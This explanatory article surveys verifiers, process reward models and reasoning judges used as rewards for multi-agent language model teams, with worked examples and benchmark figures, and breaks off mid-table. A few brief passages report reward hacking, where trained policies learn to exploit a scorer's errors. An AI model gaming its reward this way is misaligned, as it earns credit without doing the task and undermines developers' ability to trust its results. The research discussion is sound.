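# Verifier and Judge Agents as Reward Signals in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems

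## Multi-agent language model systems, verifiers and rewards

A multi-agent language model system is a group of language models, or several copies of one model with different instructions, that work on a task by reading one another's output. Developers often add a component that scores the group's work. They can use the score to choose which of several attempts to keep, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce the sort of output that earned high scores.

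Suppose a team of three agents has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3. The solver writes three lines: the numbers are 3 × 1, 3 × 2 and so on; there are 34 of them; so the sum is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 34) = 1,785. The verifier objects to the second line because 3 × 34 is 102, which is over 100. The corrector reads the solution and the objection, changes 34 to 33, and gets the correct answer, 1,683.

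Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a team with this structure for much harder problems. One model, under different prompts, drafts a proof, checks it step by step and revises it. The check produces a "bug report" that sorts faults into critical errors, which break the logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may hold but the argument is incomplete. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. The verifier accounts for only part of that gap, since the pipeline also has the model rework its draft before any checking starts.

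Each member of such a team is an agent, a language model with a role, an input and sometimes tools, such as a program that runs code. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every agent's messages and every tool result. A step is the unit that the scorer scores. Depending on the system, it can be one line of the solver's reasoning, one tool call or an agent's whole message. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to possible outputs for a given input. Three agents can share one policy and differ only in their prompts, or each can have its own. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. Huang and Yang's pipeline has no reward in this sense, because it uses the bug report to revise the proof and doesn't train the model. *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three roles and trains all of them.

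### Two jobs called "verifier"

In the team above, the verifier is one of the agents. It writes text that the corrector reads, so a bad objection can spoil a good answer. Much of the literature on training uses "verifier" for something outside the team that returns a number to the training program. That number is never part of the agents' input and affects them only by changing their weights.

An agent can be called a verifier without providing rewards. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026), the mathematics team consists of a Problem Solver, a Code Executor and a Verifier. The Verifier combines the earlier work and writes the final answer, but it does not score any agent. The rewards come from a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers call a coach. The coach scores every action from 0 to 10, based on the agent's role, its input, its output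 and any tool results.

A scorer outside the team can use the reference answer, and developers can discard the scorer when training ends. A verifier agent inside the team has to work without that answer for as long as the team is in use. To train the verifier agent as well, developers need another scorer to grade its checks.

### Rules, trained scorers and judges

The simplest scorer is a rule-based check, a program that compares an answer such as 1,683 with a stored one or runs code against tests. A trained scorer is a model fitted to labelled examples to return, for example, the probability that a solution is correct. A judge is a language model that reads the output and evaluates it, often guided only by written instructions. Trained scorers and judges overlap. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes some trained scorers that output a number directly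 and others that first write a critique and derive the number from it.

The distinction between rules and other scorers is sharper. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as the difference between checking and predicting. A rule gives the same verdict every time, but only on the property it covers. If the solver had wrongly counted 34 multiples and then made an addition error that happened to give 1,683, a rule that compares answers would accept the solution. A learned scorer can in principle catch the miscount, and it can also score work that has no stored answer, such as a plan or a proof in prose. However, its errors follow patterns, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit them, which is usually called reward hacking.

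Scorers also differ in what they score. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so in the example it would give all three agents the same credit for 1,683, even though the solver made an error and the verifier caught it. A process reward scores intermediate steps, so the line with "34" could score low and the objection to it high. But a person or model must then decide what a good step is, whereas checking a final answer against a stored one takes almost no work.

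Verifiers that score whole solutions and verifiers that score individual steps both predate the multi-agent work. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier on whole solutions labelled only by their final answers, and used it to pick the best of 100 attempts at school mathematics problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual reasoning steps and found that a verifier trained on them chose correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers. Both papers used their verifiers to select among attempts, not to train the solver.

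### From scores to a training update

These systems use policy gradient reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle. The policy produces several responses, and a scorer gives each a reward. The training program calculates each response's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below a baseline. It then adjusts the weights so that the response's tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time) become more probable in the same context if the advantage is positive, or less probable if it is negative. A larger advantage produces a larger adjustment, up to a limit that most methods set on how far one update may move the policy.

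The baseline is needed because a reward of 1 has to be judged against how often the policy already solves the problem. Another success adds little information if the policy nearly always succeeds, but is worth reinforcing if it nearly always fails.

In a team, a trajectory contains text from several models, so *Compositional RL* (2026) applies the update only to tokens that the policy produced. Training on a collaborator's text would push the policy to imitate the collaborator, which is a different aim from earning reward.

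An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the baseline, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls the default in most of the multi-agent papers surveyed there. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For response *i* with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

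Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation.

Take eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1. If the scorer accepts only one, the mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation about 0.354. The accepted response gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each of the seven others gets −0.35. If the scorer accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.463. Each accepted response now gets only 0.54, while the two failures get −1.62 each. A rare success produces a strong push towards itself, and a rare failure a strong push away. (Some implementations divide by the group size instead of the group size minus one when they compute the variance; the two figures for accepted responses are then 2.65 and 0.58.)

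When all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, however much computation they used. The same holds for dialogues and other long trajectories. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to ask a user for clarification, notes this of its own training. Its signal is also coarse, because one advantage applies to every token of every turn. If a conversation contains one useful question and one redundant question, training reinforces or discourages both.

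### When agents in a group have different inputs

The comparison within a group is fair because all eight responses answer the same question. This is easy to arrange for the solver, but the corrector's input contains the solver's draft and the verifier's report, which differ between trajectories. One corrector may receive a draft with a single mistake and another a draft too flawed to fix. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the difference in reward reflects the quality of the drafts more than the quality of the corrections.

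In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) require identical prompts within a group. They point out that if several full trajectories are run from the same problem, no two prompts match after the first turn, so every group shrinks to a single response with nothing to compare it with. They therefore branch at each agent's turn, sampling several candidate messages from the same situation (four in their experiments), comparing them, and continuing from the one with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues' *MarsRL* also samples a fresh group for each input that it passes to the next agent. Branching restores the fair comparison but requires more generation at every turn. Continuing from the best candidate may also give later agents better inputs in training than they will get in use.

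Li and colleagues instead did not use groups. They used REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch, typically a thousand responses or more, so it works even with one response per input. Hu and colleagues also offer a variant that first subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch.

A toy batch makes the difference visible. Put together the two groups from the earlier example, a hard question with one success in eight and an easy question with six:

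| Method | Success, hard question | Success, easy question | Failure, hard question | Failure, easy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.47 | 0.54 | −0.35 | −1.62 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | 2.20 | 0.63 | −0.31 | −1.88 |

Plain REINFORCE++ gives every success the same advantage, whatever the difficulty. Li and colleagues write that it handles the diversity of inputs naturally, which is somewhat overstated. It removes the need for matched inputs but doesn't correct for differences between them, so a corrector still gets credit for being given an easy draft. This luck tends to average out over many samples, so it mostly adds noise to the updates.

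Hu and colleagues also object that GRPO's advantage "explodes" when rewards within a group are nearly equal. The advantage is in fact bounded, at 2.47 for a group of eight, but small differences in reward can still produce large differences in advantage. If a judge gives seven responses 0.70 and the eighth 0.71, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it were the only correct answer. This problem does not arise with a rule-based check that returns 0 or 1, but if a judge's scores vary randomly by 0.01, the model is trained on noise.

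The experimental evidence for the whole-batch method is moderate and comes from single models, not teams. Hu and colleagues trained on just 30 competition problems from 2024 and tested on the 2025 competition. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems and 0% on the new ones. REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%, so it memorised less but gained hardly any more skill. In a more realistic test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. The version of REINFORCE++ that uses the group mean averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO. This version again needs groups of outputs that share an input, so developers can use it for a late agent in a pipeline only if they branch the run to produce such groups.

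Pooling causes another problem when several agents share the statistics. In the example team, the corrector acts only after the verifier has objected, so its problems are harder on average and its average reward will probably be lower than the solver's. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show mathematically that using one mean and standard deviation for all agents can inflate the updates of an agent whose rewards are far from the shared mean, and they observed the resulting spikes in training. They compute a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent. On teams built from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, this improved average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search tasks. Their analysis concerns groups of trajectories for one task, but the argument applies equally to normalising over a batch that mixes agents, as Li and colleagues do.

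Anyone who trains a team this way must decide whether the scorer should evaluate the corrector's 1,683, the solver's miscount, or the verifier's objection. They must also decide how to turn the scores into a reward for each agent, given that a team can finish with the right answer even though its verifier rejected a draft that was already correct. Finally, they must consider how the agents will behave once they are trained to increase that reward. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild form of this last problem without any reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved as their verifier chose from more candidate solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

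## Models trained to score individual steps

A scorer needs training examples with labeled steps to identify the solver's miscount and not just the wrong total that follows from it. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on such examples. It receives the problem and the work so far, and returns a number for the latest step. Depending on the labels, that number estimates either whether the step is correct or how likely the work is to reach a correct answer from there. The two estimates can differ. For example, the solver's line "there are 34 of them" was wrong, but the team still had a good chance of success after it because its verifier could catch the mistake.

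### Human marks and formal proofs

People can judge the correctness of each step directly. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark the lines of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral mark let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguous lines. They favoured wrong solutions that their current scorer rated highly, because labelling solutions with obvious errors would have been a poor use of the labellers' time. They retrained the scorer as new labels came in.

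*LeanPRM* (2026) replaces the labeller with a program. It translates each line of a proof into Lean, a formal language with an automatic checker, and labels the line correct if the checker accepts the translation. This method can also mislabel lines. One proof used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation cited the library theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept, so the program labelled a sound line "incorrect".

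Even accurate labels can follow different conventions. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with the first error marked, counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests that this mismatch explains most of its scorer's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

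### Continuing from a partial solution

The commonest automatic method needs only a stored final answer. A model continues several times from the step in question, and a program counts how many continuations reach the answer. If 3 of 10 succeed, the step's estimated value is 0.3. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo estimate, because it replaces an unknown probability with the result of random trials. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to turn K successes in N continuations into a label:

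- soft label = K / N
- hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, otherwise 0

If 3 of 10 continuations from a step succeed, the step gets a soft label of 0.3 but a hard label of 1, the same hard label it would get if all 10 succeeded.

Ten continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's chance of success. Exactly 3 successes in 10 will occur about 13% of the time if the true chance is 0.15 and about 12% of the time if it is 0.5, so the result hardly distinguishes the two. A scorer trained to reproduce 0.3 would partly be learning sampling noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count, 3 out of 10, and not as the exact value 0.3.

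More continuations reduce this noise, but the estimate still depends on the model that continues. A step's value is the probability that the model reaches the answer from it, which for the same sound step might be 0.9 with a strong model and 0.1 with a weak one. With eight continuations, the weak model would fail every time in 43% of cases, and a hard label would then mark the sound step as wrong. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in Monte Carlo labels to such limits of the continuing model.

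*Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out the opposite mistake, in which a wrong step counts as correct because the model later repairs it. If a model repairs an error in one continuation out of five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight continuations will succeed, and one success is enough for a positive hard label. In a team with a corrector, such repairs are part of the design, so a Monte Carlo label on the solver's miscount would measure how well the team recovers from it. That is useful for predicting the outcome but misleading as a reward for the solver.

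The method also takes a lot of computation. In *Beyond the First Error*, generating eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 processors, or some 83 seconds of processor time per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common way to reduce this by finding only the first error, then labeling everything before it correct and everything after it incorrect. OmegaPRM finds that error by binary search, so a flawed solution of 16 steps needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16. The search assumes that success becomes rare after the first error and stays rare, which would not hold with a good corrector.

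*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scorers trained on labels from different sources. On ProcessBench, the scorer trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples did best, followed by the one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a judge. The scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels did worst, despite having the largest dataset. ProcessBench somewhat favours human labels because it tests whether a scorer can find the first error, and human annotators mark errors. Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer, which may be more useful for a scorer that chooses which partial solution to pursue.

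### Passing results back through a tree: MASPRM

In a team of agents, the natural step to score is an agent's whole message. A plan or a question to another agent is often neither correct nor incorrect, so its effect on the team's chance of success is easier to define than its correctness. *MASPRM* (Multi-Agent System Process Reward Model; Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) presents a scorer of this kind.

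Their teams have fixed members who act in a fixed order. For mathematics, a Reader extracts the facts, a Planner proposes a method, a Solver carries it out, and a Verifier checks the result and gives the final answer. A communication graph fixes who can send messages to whom. The record of the work is a routed transcript, an ordered list of entries that each contain a speaker, a message and a recipient. The state before turn *t* is

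sₜ = (x, Hₜ₋₁, iₜ)

where x is the problem, Hₜ₋₁ the transcript so far and iₜ the agent whose turn it is. That agent writes its message from a local view, which contains only the entries that it sent or received. The Solver, for instance, receives the Planner's message but not the Reader's. The scorer receives the full transcript and the identity of the acting agent, so it can check whether a plan dropped a fact that the Reader had found.

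The labels come from Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many continuations of the same beginning. At each turn the acting agent proposes up to three messages, each of which starts a new branch. When an attempt reaches a final answer, the program records a score for every message on the path, +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A message's value is the average of its recorded scores. Three successes and seven failures give (3 − 7) / 10 = −0.4, which is the earlier 0.3 converted from a 0-to-1 scale to a scale from −1 to 1.

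To decide which branch to try next, the search picks the message *a* with the highest

Q(a) + c √( ln(1 + N) / (1 + n(a)) )

where Q(a) is its current value, n(a) the number of attempts that have passed through it, and N the total for all the candidates at that point. The second term favours messages with few attempts. Yazdani and colleagues set c to 4, which is large beside values between −1 and 1, so the search spreads its attempts widely.

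If the 40 attempts per problem are spread evenly, each of the Reader's three messages gets about 13, each of the nine plans about four, and each of the 27 solutions one or two. The labels for the Solver are therefore much rougher than those for the Reader, although less can go wrong after the Solver has finished.

The scorer does not learn to reproduce these values. It learns to rank siblings, which are alternative messages from the same state. Two plans written from the same Reader message differ only in the plan, which makes the comparison fair in the same way as Zhao and colleagues' branching in *Stronger-MAS*. For each pair, let s⁺ be the state after the message with the higher search value and s⁻ the state after the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the scorer's outputs V into a probability that s⁺ is better:

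P(s⁺ beats s⁻) = exp V(s⁺) / (exp V(s⁺) + exp V(s⁻))

Training minimises −log P. If the scorer gives the better plan 0.6 and the worse one 0.2, P is about 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. If it swaps those scores, P falls to 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.91. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers kept at most eight pairs per problem, pairing the highest-valued messages with the lowest.

The loss depends only on the difference between two siblings' scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't force a score of 0.5 to mean the same thing in different branches. Some searches that use MASPRM still compare messages across branches and work well, which suggests that the scorer learns a roughly common scale.

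### What MASPRM adds to an outcome scorer

For comparison, Yazdani and colleagues trained an outcome scorer on the same searches, using only complete transcripts and their final results. All the agents were copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the scorers had either 1.5 or 7 billion. The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K, 1,319 problems), competition mathematics (MATH, 2,000), general knowledge (MMLU, 1,531) and logical reading (LogiQA, 651). In the main comparison, each scorer guided a tree search of ten attempts per problem. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

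| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no scorer | 47.2 | 31.0 | 48.4 | 32.5 |
| Outcome scorer, 1.5B | 66.8 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
| MASPRM, 1.5B | 69.8 | 47.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| Outcome scorer, 7B | 68.4 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| MASPRM, 7B | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

When the two scorers were the same size, MASPRM outperformed the outcome scorer by 2.0 to 3.0 points with the smaller model and 4.1 to 14.5 with the larger. The searches used similar numbers of agent messages, but MASPRM scored every new message, about 34 per problem on GSM8K, while the outcome scorer could score only the ten completed attempts. This is an advantage of scoring steps, and it added little time, since a score took 0.16 seconds and an agent's message took 18.94 seconds.

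The advantage shrinks or disappears when the scorer does not influence the work in progress. When the team made five independent attempts and the scorers only weighted the votes for each final answer, the small outcome scorer matched MASPRM or beat it by up to 1.2 points.

Much of the gain also depends on the sibling comparisons. Yazdani and colleagues trained a second version of MASPRM to predict the search values directly. With 1.5 billion parameters, this version scored 65.5% on GSM8K and 44.1% on MATH, so step labels from the tree search were not enough by themselves to beat the outcome scorer on either benchmark. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 73.3% on GSM8K, which cut the 14.5-point lead to 4.9 points.

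A 7B scorer also lost between 2.2 and 5.5 points when it saw only the acting agent's local view instead of the full transcript. When the researchers replaced the agents with Llama 3.2 3B, the same 7B scorer still beat the outcome scorer by 4.0 to 8.0 points. A message's exact value depends on which agents continue from it, but the ranking of two messages seems to depend on this less.

Yazdani and colleagues used MASPRM only to guide the search for an answer, not to train the agents. Their results therefore do not show whether agents trained with it as a reward would improve or learn to exploit it.

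*KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also took labels from tree search over agents' messages, including those of a Reader, Planner, Solver and Verifier. It trained on the values themselves, rescaled from 0 to 1, and focused on the computation needed for scoring. An ordinary PRM reprocesses the whole transcript for every score, but the model that wrote the transcript already holds the intermediate results of processing it in memory, in its key-value cache. KV-PRM adds one token to that cache and reads the score from the model's response.

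With transcripts of about 5,000 tokens, this reduces the computation per score by a factor of up to 5,000 and the latency by a factor of up to 37, and it is at least as accurate as a PRM reading the text. The savings are largest for long transcripts and searches with many candidates. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, scoring already took less than a hundredth as long as writing a message, so a faster scorer would hardly have shortened the search.

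### Two methods called AgentPRM

Two research groups gave the name AgentPRM to different methods. Both methods count each turn as one step and score the actions of a single agent in an environment such as a shopping website or a text game, where actions are not clearly right or wrong. Both groups then used the scores to train agents.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train one model to capture what they call promise and progress. Promise is the chance of eventual success after an action, written Q. Progress is the change in that chance from the previous action:

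Aₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁

If an action raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, its promise is 0.5 and its progress is 0.2. The model still gives a single number per action, but the training loss penalises errors in that number and, separately, errors in the difference between consecutive numbers. Overestimating two successive actions by 0.1 each adds no penalty under the second term, while overestimating the first by 0.1 and underestimating the second by 0.1 is penalised as an error of 0.2. Xi and colleagues include progress because some useful actions seem to lead away from the goal, such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment on it.

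Their labels do not require repeated continuations. They use temporal-difference learning, in which the scorer's own later predictions help to correct its earlier ones. Suppose that it predicts 0.4 after the first action and 0.5 after the second, and that the third action completes the task. The prediction rose by 0.1 and then by another 0.5 when the result came in. The target for the first action is 0.4 plus these later changes, each weighted by 0.95 for every step of distance (ignoring any further discount for delay):

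0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.95² × 0.5 ≈ 0.95

If the third action had failed, the last change would have been −0.5 and the target about 0.04. A label from a single trajectory is therefore close to 0 or 1, and the scorer has to average over many trajectories to learn the true chance of success.

With Qwen2.5-3B as the agent, Xi and colleagues used the scores to choose among actions in a beam search, which develops several partial attempts at once and keeps the best. In the widest search, the agent guided by AgentPRM completed 76.0% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 54.5% using a scorer trained only on promise and 57.0% using an outcome scorer. In TextCraft, a crafting game, it completed 56.7%, compared with 44.3% and 43.3%. In BabyAI, a grid world, AgentPRM beat the promise-only scorer by 0.7 points. Each test had between 90 and 100 tasks, so the differences in WebShop and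 TextCraft are substantial, but the one in BabyAI is too small to mean much.

Monte Carlo labels required 1.5 to 2.8 times as many sampled tokens and gave lower accuracy, 70.5% in the same WebShop search. But these were hard labels, where a step got a 1 if at least one of 16 continuations succeeded, so the comparison does not show how well soft labels would have done. Xi and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, and report steadier improvement than with the other scorers.

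The other AgentPRM is older. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trains the scorer and the agent in turn, an arrangement known as actor-critic, in which the agent is the actor and the scorer the critic. Each round has three stages:

1. The current agent plays about 10,000 games, often repeating the same task. For each situation and action, a program averages the results of all the games that passed through it.
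2. The scorer learns to predict these averages.
3. The agent trains to choose actions that the scorer rates highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version.

The averages are Monte Carlo estimates from ordinary complete games, made without a search tree or deliberate restarts. Choudhury argues that beam search is impractical for many agents because the effects of actions in a real environment are uncertain and a program cannot list the possible next states in advance. Xi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by working in simulators where the same action always has the same effect.

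Retraining the scorer each round also updates its values, which describe the agent that played the games and go out of date as the agent improves. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, Llama 3.2 3B started at 64.9% success on 134 unfamiliar tasks and reached 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round, the gains levelled off as the agent began to exploit errors in the scorer. The final agent reached 91.0% when it sampled 16 candidate actions at every turn and the scorer picked one.

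Choudhury also tried a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of actions from the same situation and found little difference from predicting the averages, whereas Yazdani and colleagues saw clear gains from ranking. Differences in how they collected data may explain the different results. Ordinary games seldom return to exactly the same situation, so Choudhury had to discard most situations because they had no second action to compare. Tree search creates alternative actions at every turn.

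A variant called InversePRM does not use the game's result. It learns from 10,000 demonstrations by an expert agent, using scores that separate the expert's moves from the learner's own. After two rounds the learner reached 86.6%, close to the expert's 91.0%. Simple imitation of the same demonstrations gave 63.4%, which Choudhury attributes to the imitator's inability to recover once it strays from the expert's path. InversePRM still needs supervision, but from a good expert instead of the game's result.

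### Training without step labels or answers

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) rely on a language model's existing ability to recognise mistakes, without step labels, stored answers or demonstrations. They read this ability from the probabilities that the model assigns to "+" and "−" after each line.

Take the solver's three lines, and suppose that the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after the first line, 0.4 after the second and 0.7 after the third. The method scores every possible position of the first error by multiplying the probabilities of the corresponding marks:

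| First error | Marks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | − | 0.1 |
| Line 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Line 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252 |

The most plausible first error is in line 2, where the miscount is. (Gadetsky and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking.)

So far, the model judges one solution at a time. The researchers then join about 13 marked solutions into one long input, so that the model assesses each solution using the earlier ones and their proposed marks as examples. A set of marks scores well if the model rates the whole set as plausible. The PRM, a small set of weights added to the same model, proposes error positions for all the solutions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. Once trained, the PRM scores each solution separately, like any other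 PRM.

The joint score can be high whatever the solutions contain if the marks place the first error in line 1 of every solution or show no errors in any of them, because the model can easily continue such a simple pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two categories. They also reward the PRM for keeping some uncertainty about the first error's position, because when this reward was too small, the PRM settled on near-certain answers within 400 updates.

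The training was not entirely unsupervised. The solutions came from Lightman and colleagues' dataset with the labels removed, but that team had selected many of them using answer checks and a scorer trained on human marks. The dataset therefore contains more subtle errors than a random sample would.

With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the base, the trained PRM outperformed the one-at-a-time judge on all four parts of ProcessBench. The benchmark reports F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. F1 rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on school mathematics and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. The Omni-MATH result is still weak in absolute terms, since the PRM located the first error in 34% of the flawed solutions and accepted only 48% of the correct ones.

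The unsupervised PRM did better at choosing among complete solutions. When it picked one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, accuracy averaged 60.1% over three benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the same solutions with their human labels. But all ten PRMs compared fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely separates good scorers from mediocre ones. In reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy was about 4 points higher when the unsupervised PRM supplied the reward than when a rule-based answer check did. However, at least one other policy eventually learned to exploit the PRM.

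In all of these experiments, the model scored lines of mathematics written by a single solver, using a prompt that asked whether each line was correct. To score a team's messages in the same way, developers would need a prompt that defines a good plan or a good objection, and a base model that can already recognise one.

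## Judges that reason and use tools before scoring

A trained step scorer returns a score after a single pass over the text. Before scoring, a judge can write a critique or run code to check a calculation. This takes more computation per score, but the critique records what the judge flagged as wrong.

### From input to critique

Suppose a judge has to score the solver's draft from the earlier example, with its wrong total of 1,785. The judge's input contains instructions, the task and the draft. Some systems add the reference answer, 1,683, so the judge only has to decide whether the two answers match. Without the reference, the judge has to find the miscount. The input may also include the agent's role and the results of its tool calls, as it does for Li and colleagues' coach.

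The judge then writes its critique, for example that 3 × 34 is 102 and therefore too large. It ends with a score in a fixed place, usually between two tags, so that a program can extract it. The score depends on the critique as well as the draft, because a language model generates each token from all the text before it. A judge that miscalculates in its critique will usually give a score that reflects the error.

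In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge analyses two attempts at the same task, then rates each from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct), with 10 as borderline. In practice, letters replace the numbers so that every level is a single token.

### Reading the score from probabilities

Before the model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that it gives the scores 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The most likely score is 3, and an ordinary judge would print that. The expected score is the average weighted by probability:

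0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5

If the probabilities for another attempt are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the most likely score is again 3, but the expected score is 2.9. The two attempts therefore get the same printed score but different expected scores.

Kwok and colleagues use the expected score and average it over several criteria and repetitions:

R = (1 / CK) Σ p(v) φ(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of score token v, and φ(v) is its numerical value. The sum runs over all score tokens, for each of C criteria and K repetitions. Repetition is still useful because the probabilities describe only the last token, given one critique, and the judge might have written a different critique. Averaging over more critiques reduces this random variation but not any error that the critiques share.

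In one of their test cases, the probabilities held information that the printed scores lacked. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. The other made the comparison on an altered copy and failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged this pair 100 times. On a five-point scale, its printed scores were higher for the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties by coin flip would have given about 56 correct choices. Expected scores computed from the probabilities on the same scale never tied and were right 69 times. With 20 levels, they were right 77 times.

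The advantage is less clear in another of their experiments. GPT-5.5 does not expose its token probabilities, so they had it write the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash assign the scores. GPT-5.5's own printed scores ranked the better attempt higher in 74.9% of comparisons and tied in 10.9%. The two models together reached 80.1% with no ties. Breaking GPT-5.5's ties by coin flip would have given about 80.4%, so the expected scores resolved them no better than chance. In training, such arbitrary differences can be worse than ties, because GRPO magnifies them.

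Splitting the question into separate criteria also helped. On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a judge using a single criterion chose correctly in 75.2% to 76.4% of cases. Averaging its scores on three criteria (whether the work met the specification, whether the output was right, and whether the logs showed errors) raised accuracy to 78.3%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times instead of running it once raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

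For their main results, Kwok and colleagues used three criteria and eight repetitions, so they ran 24 evaluations for each pair they compared. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks on average. The judge's choice among five attempts solved 86.5%, or about three more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%.

They also added the scores to a rule-based reward while training Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with GRPO. The scores can differ among eight wrong answers, which would otherwise all have an advantage of zero. Training reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps, averaged over three runs. That figure excludes the judge's computation, which could easily cancel the saving.

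### Checking forwards and backwards

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) divides the checking between two agents. The forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the last. The backward agent starts from the final answer and works out what would have to be true for it to be correct. In the running example, the forward agent would test the count of 34, and the backward agent would find that a sum of 1,785 requires a 34th multiple, 102, which the problem excludes.

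Each agent works in three stages. It first lists what it will check, then goes through the list with up to three calls to a Python interpreter, and finally reviews its findings and answers "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True", averaged over the two agents. When a solver is going to revise its work, a solution passes only if both agents accept it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, for both roles. They first had a language model check solutions whose correctness they knew, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. Because they filtered only on the verdict, a check that was right for a bad reason could stay in the data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 such checks, then trained it with GRPO on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

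The paper's headline result is an advantage of 25.2 points over outcome scorers. It comes from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where each scorer chose among the same 128 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of correct choices there and on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions:

| Scorer | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
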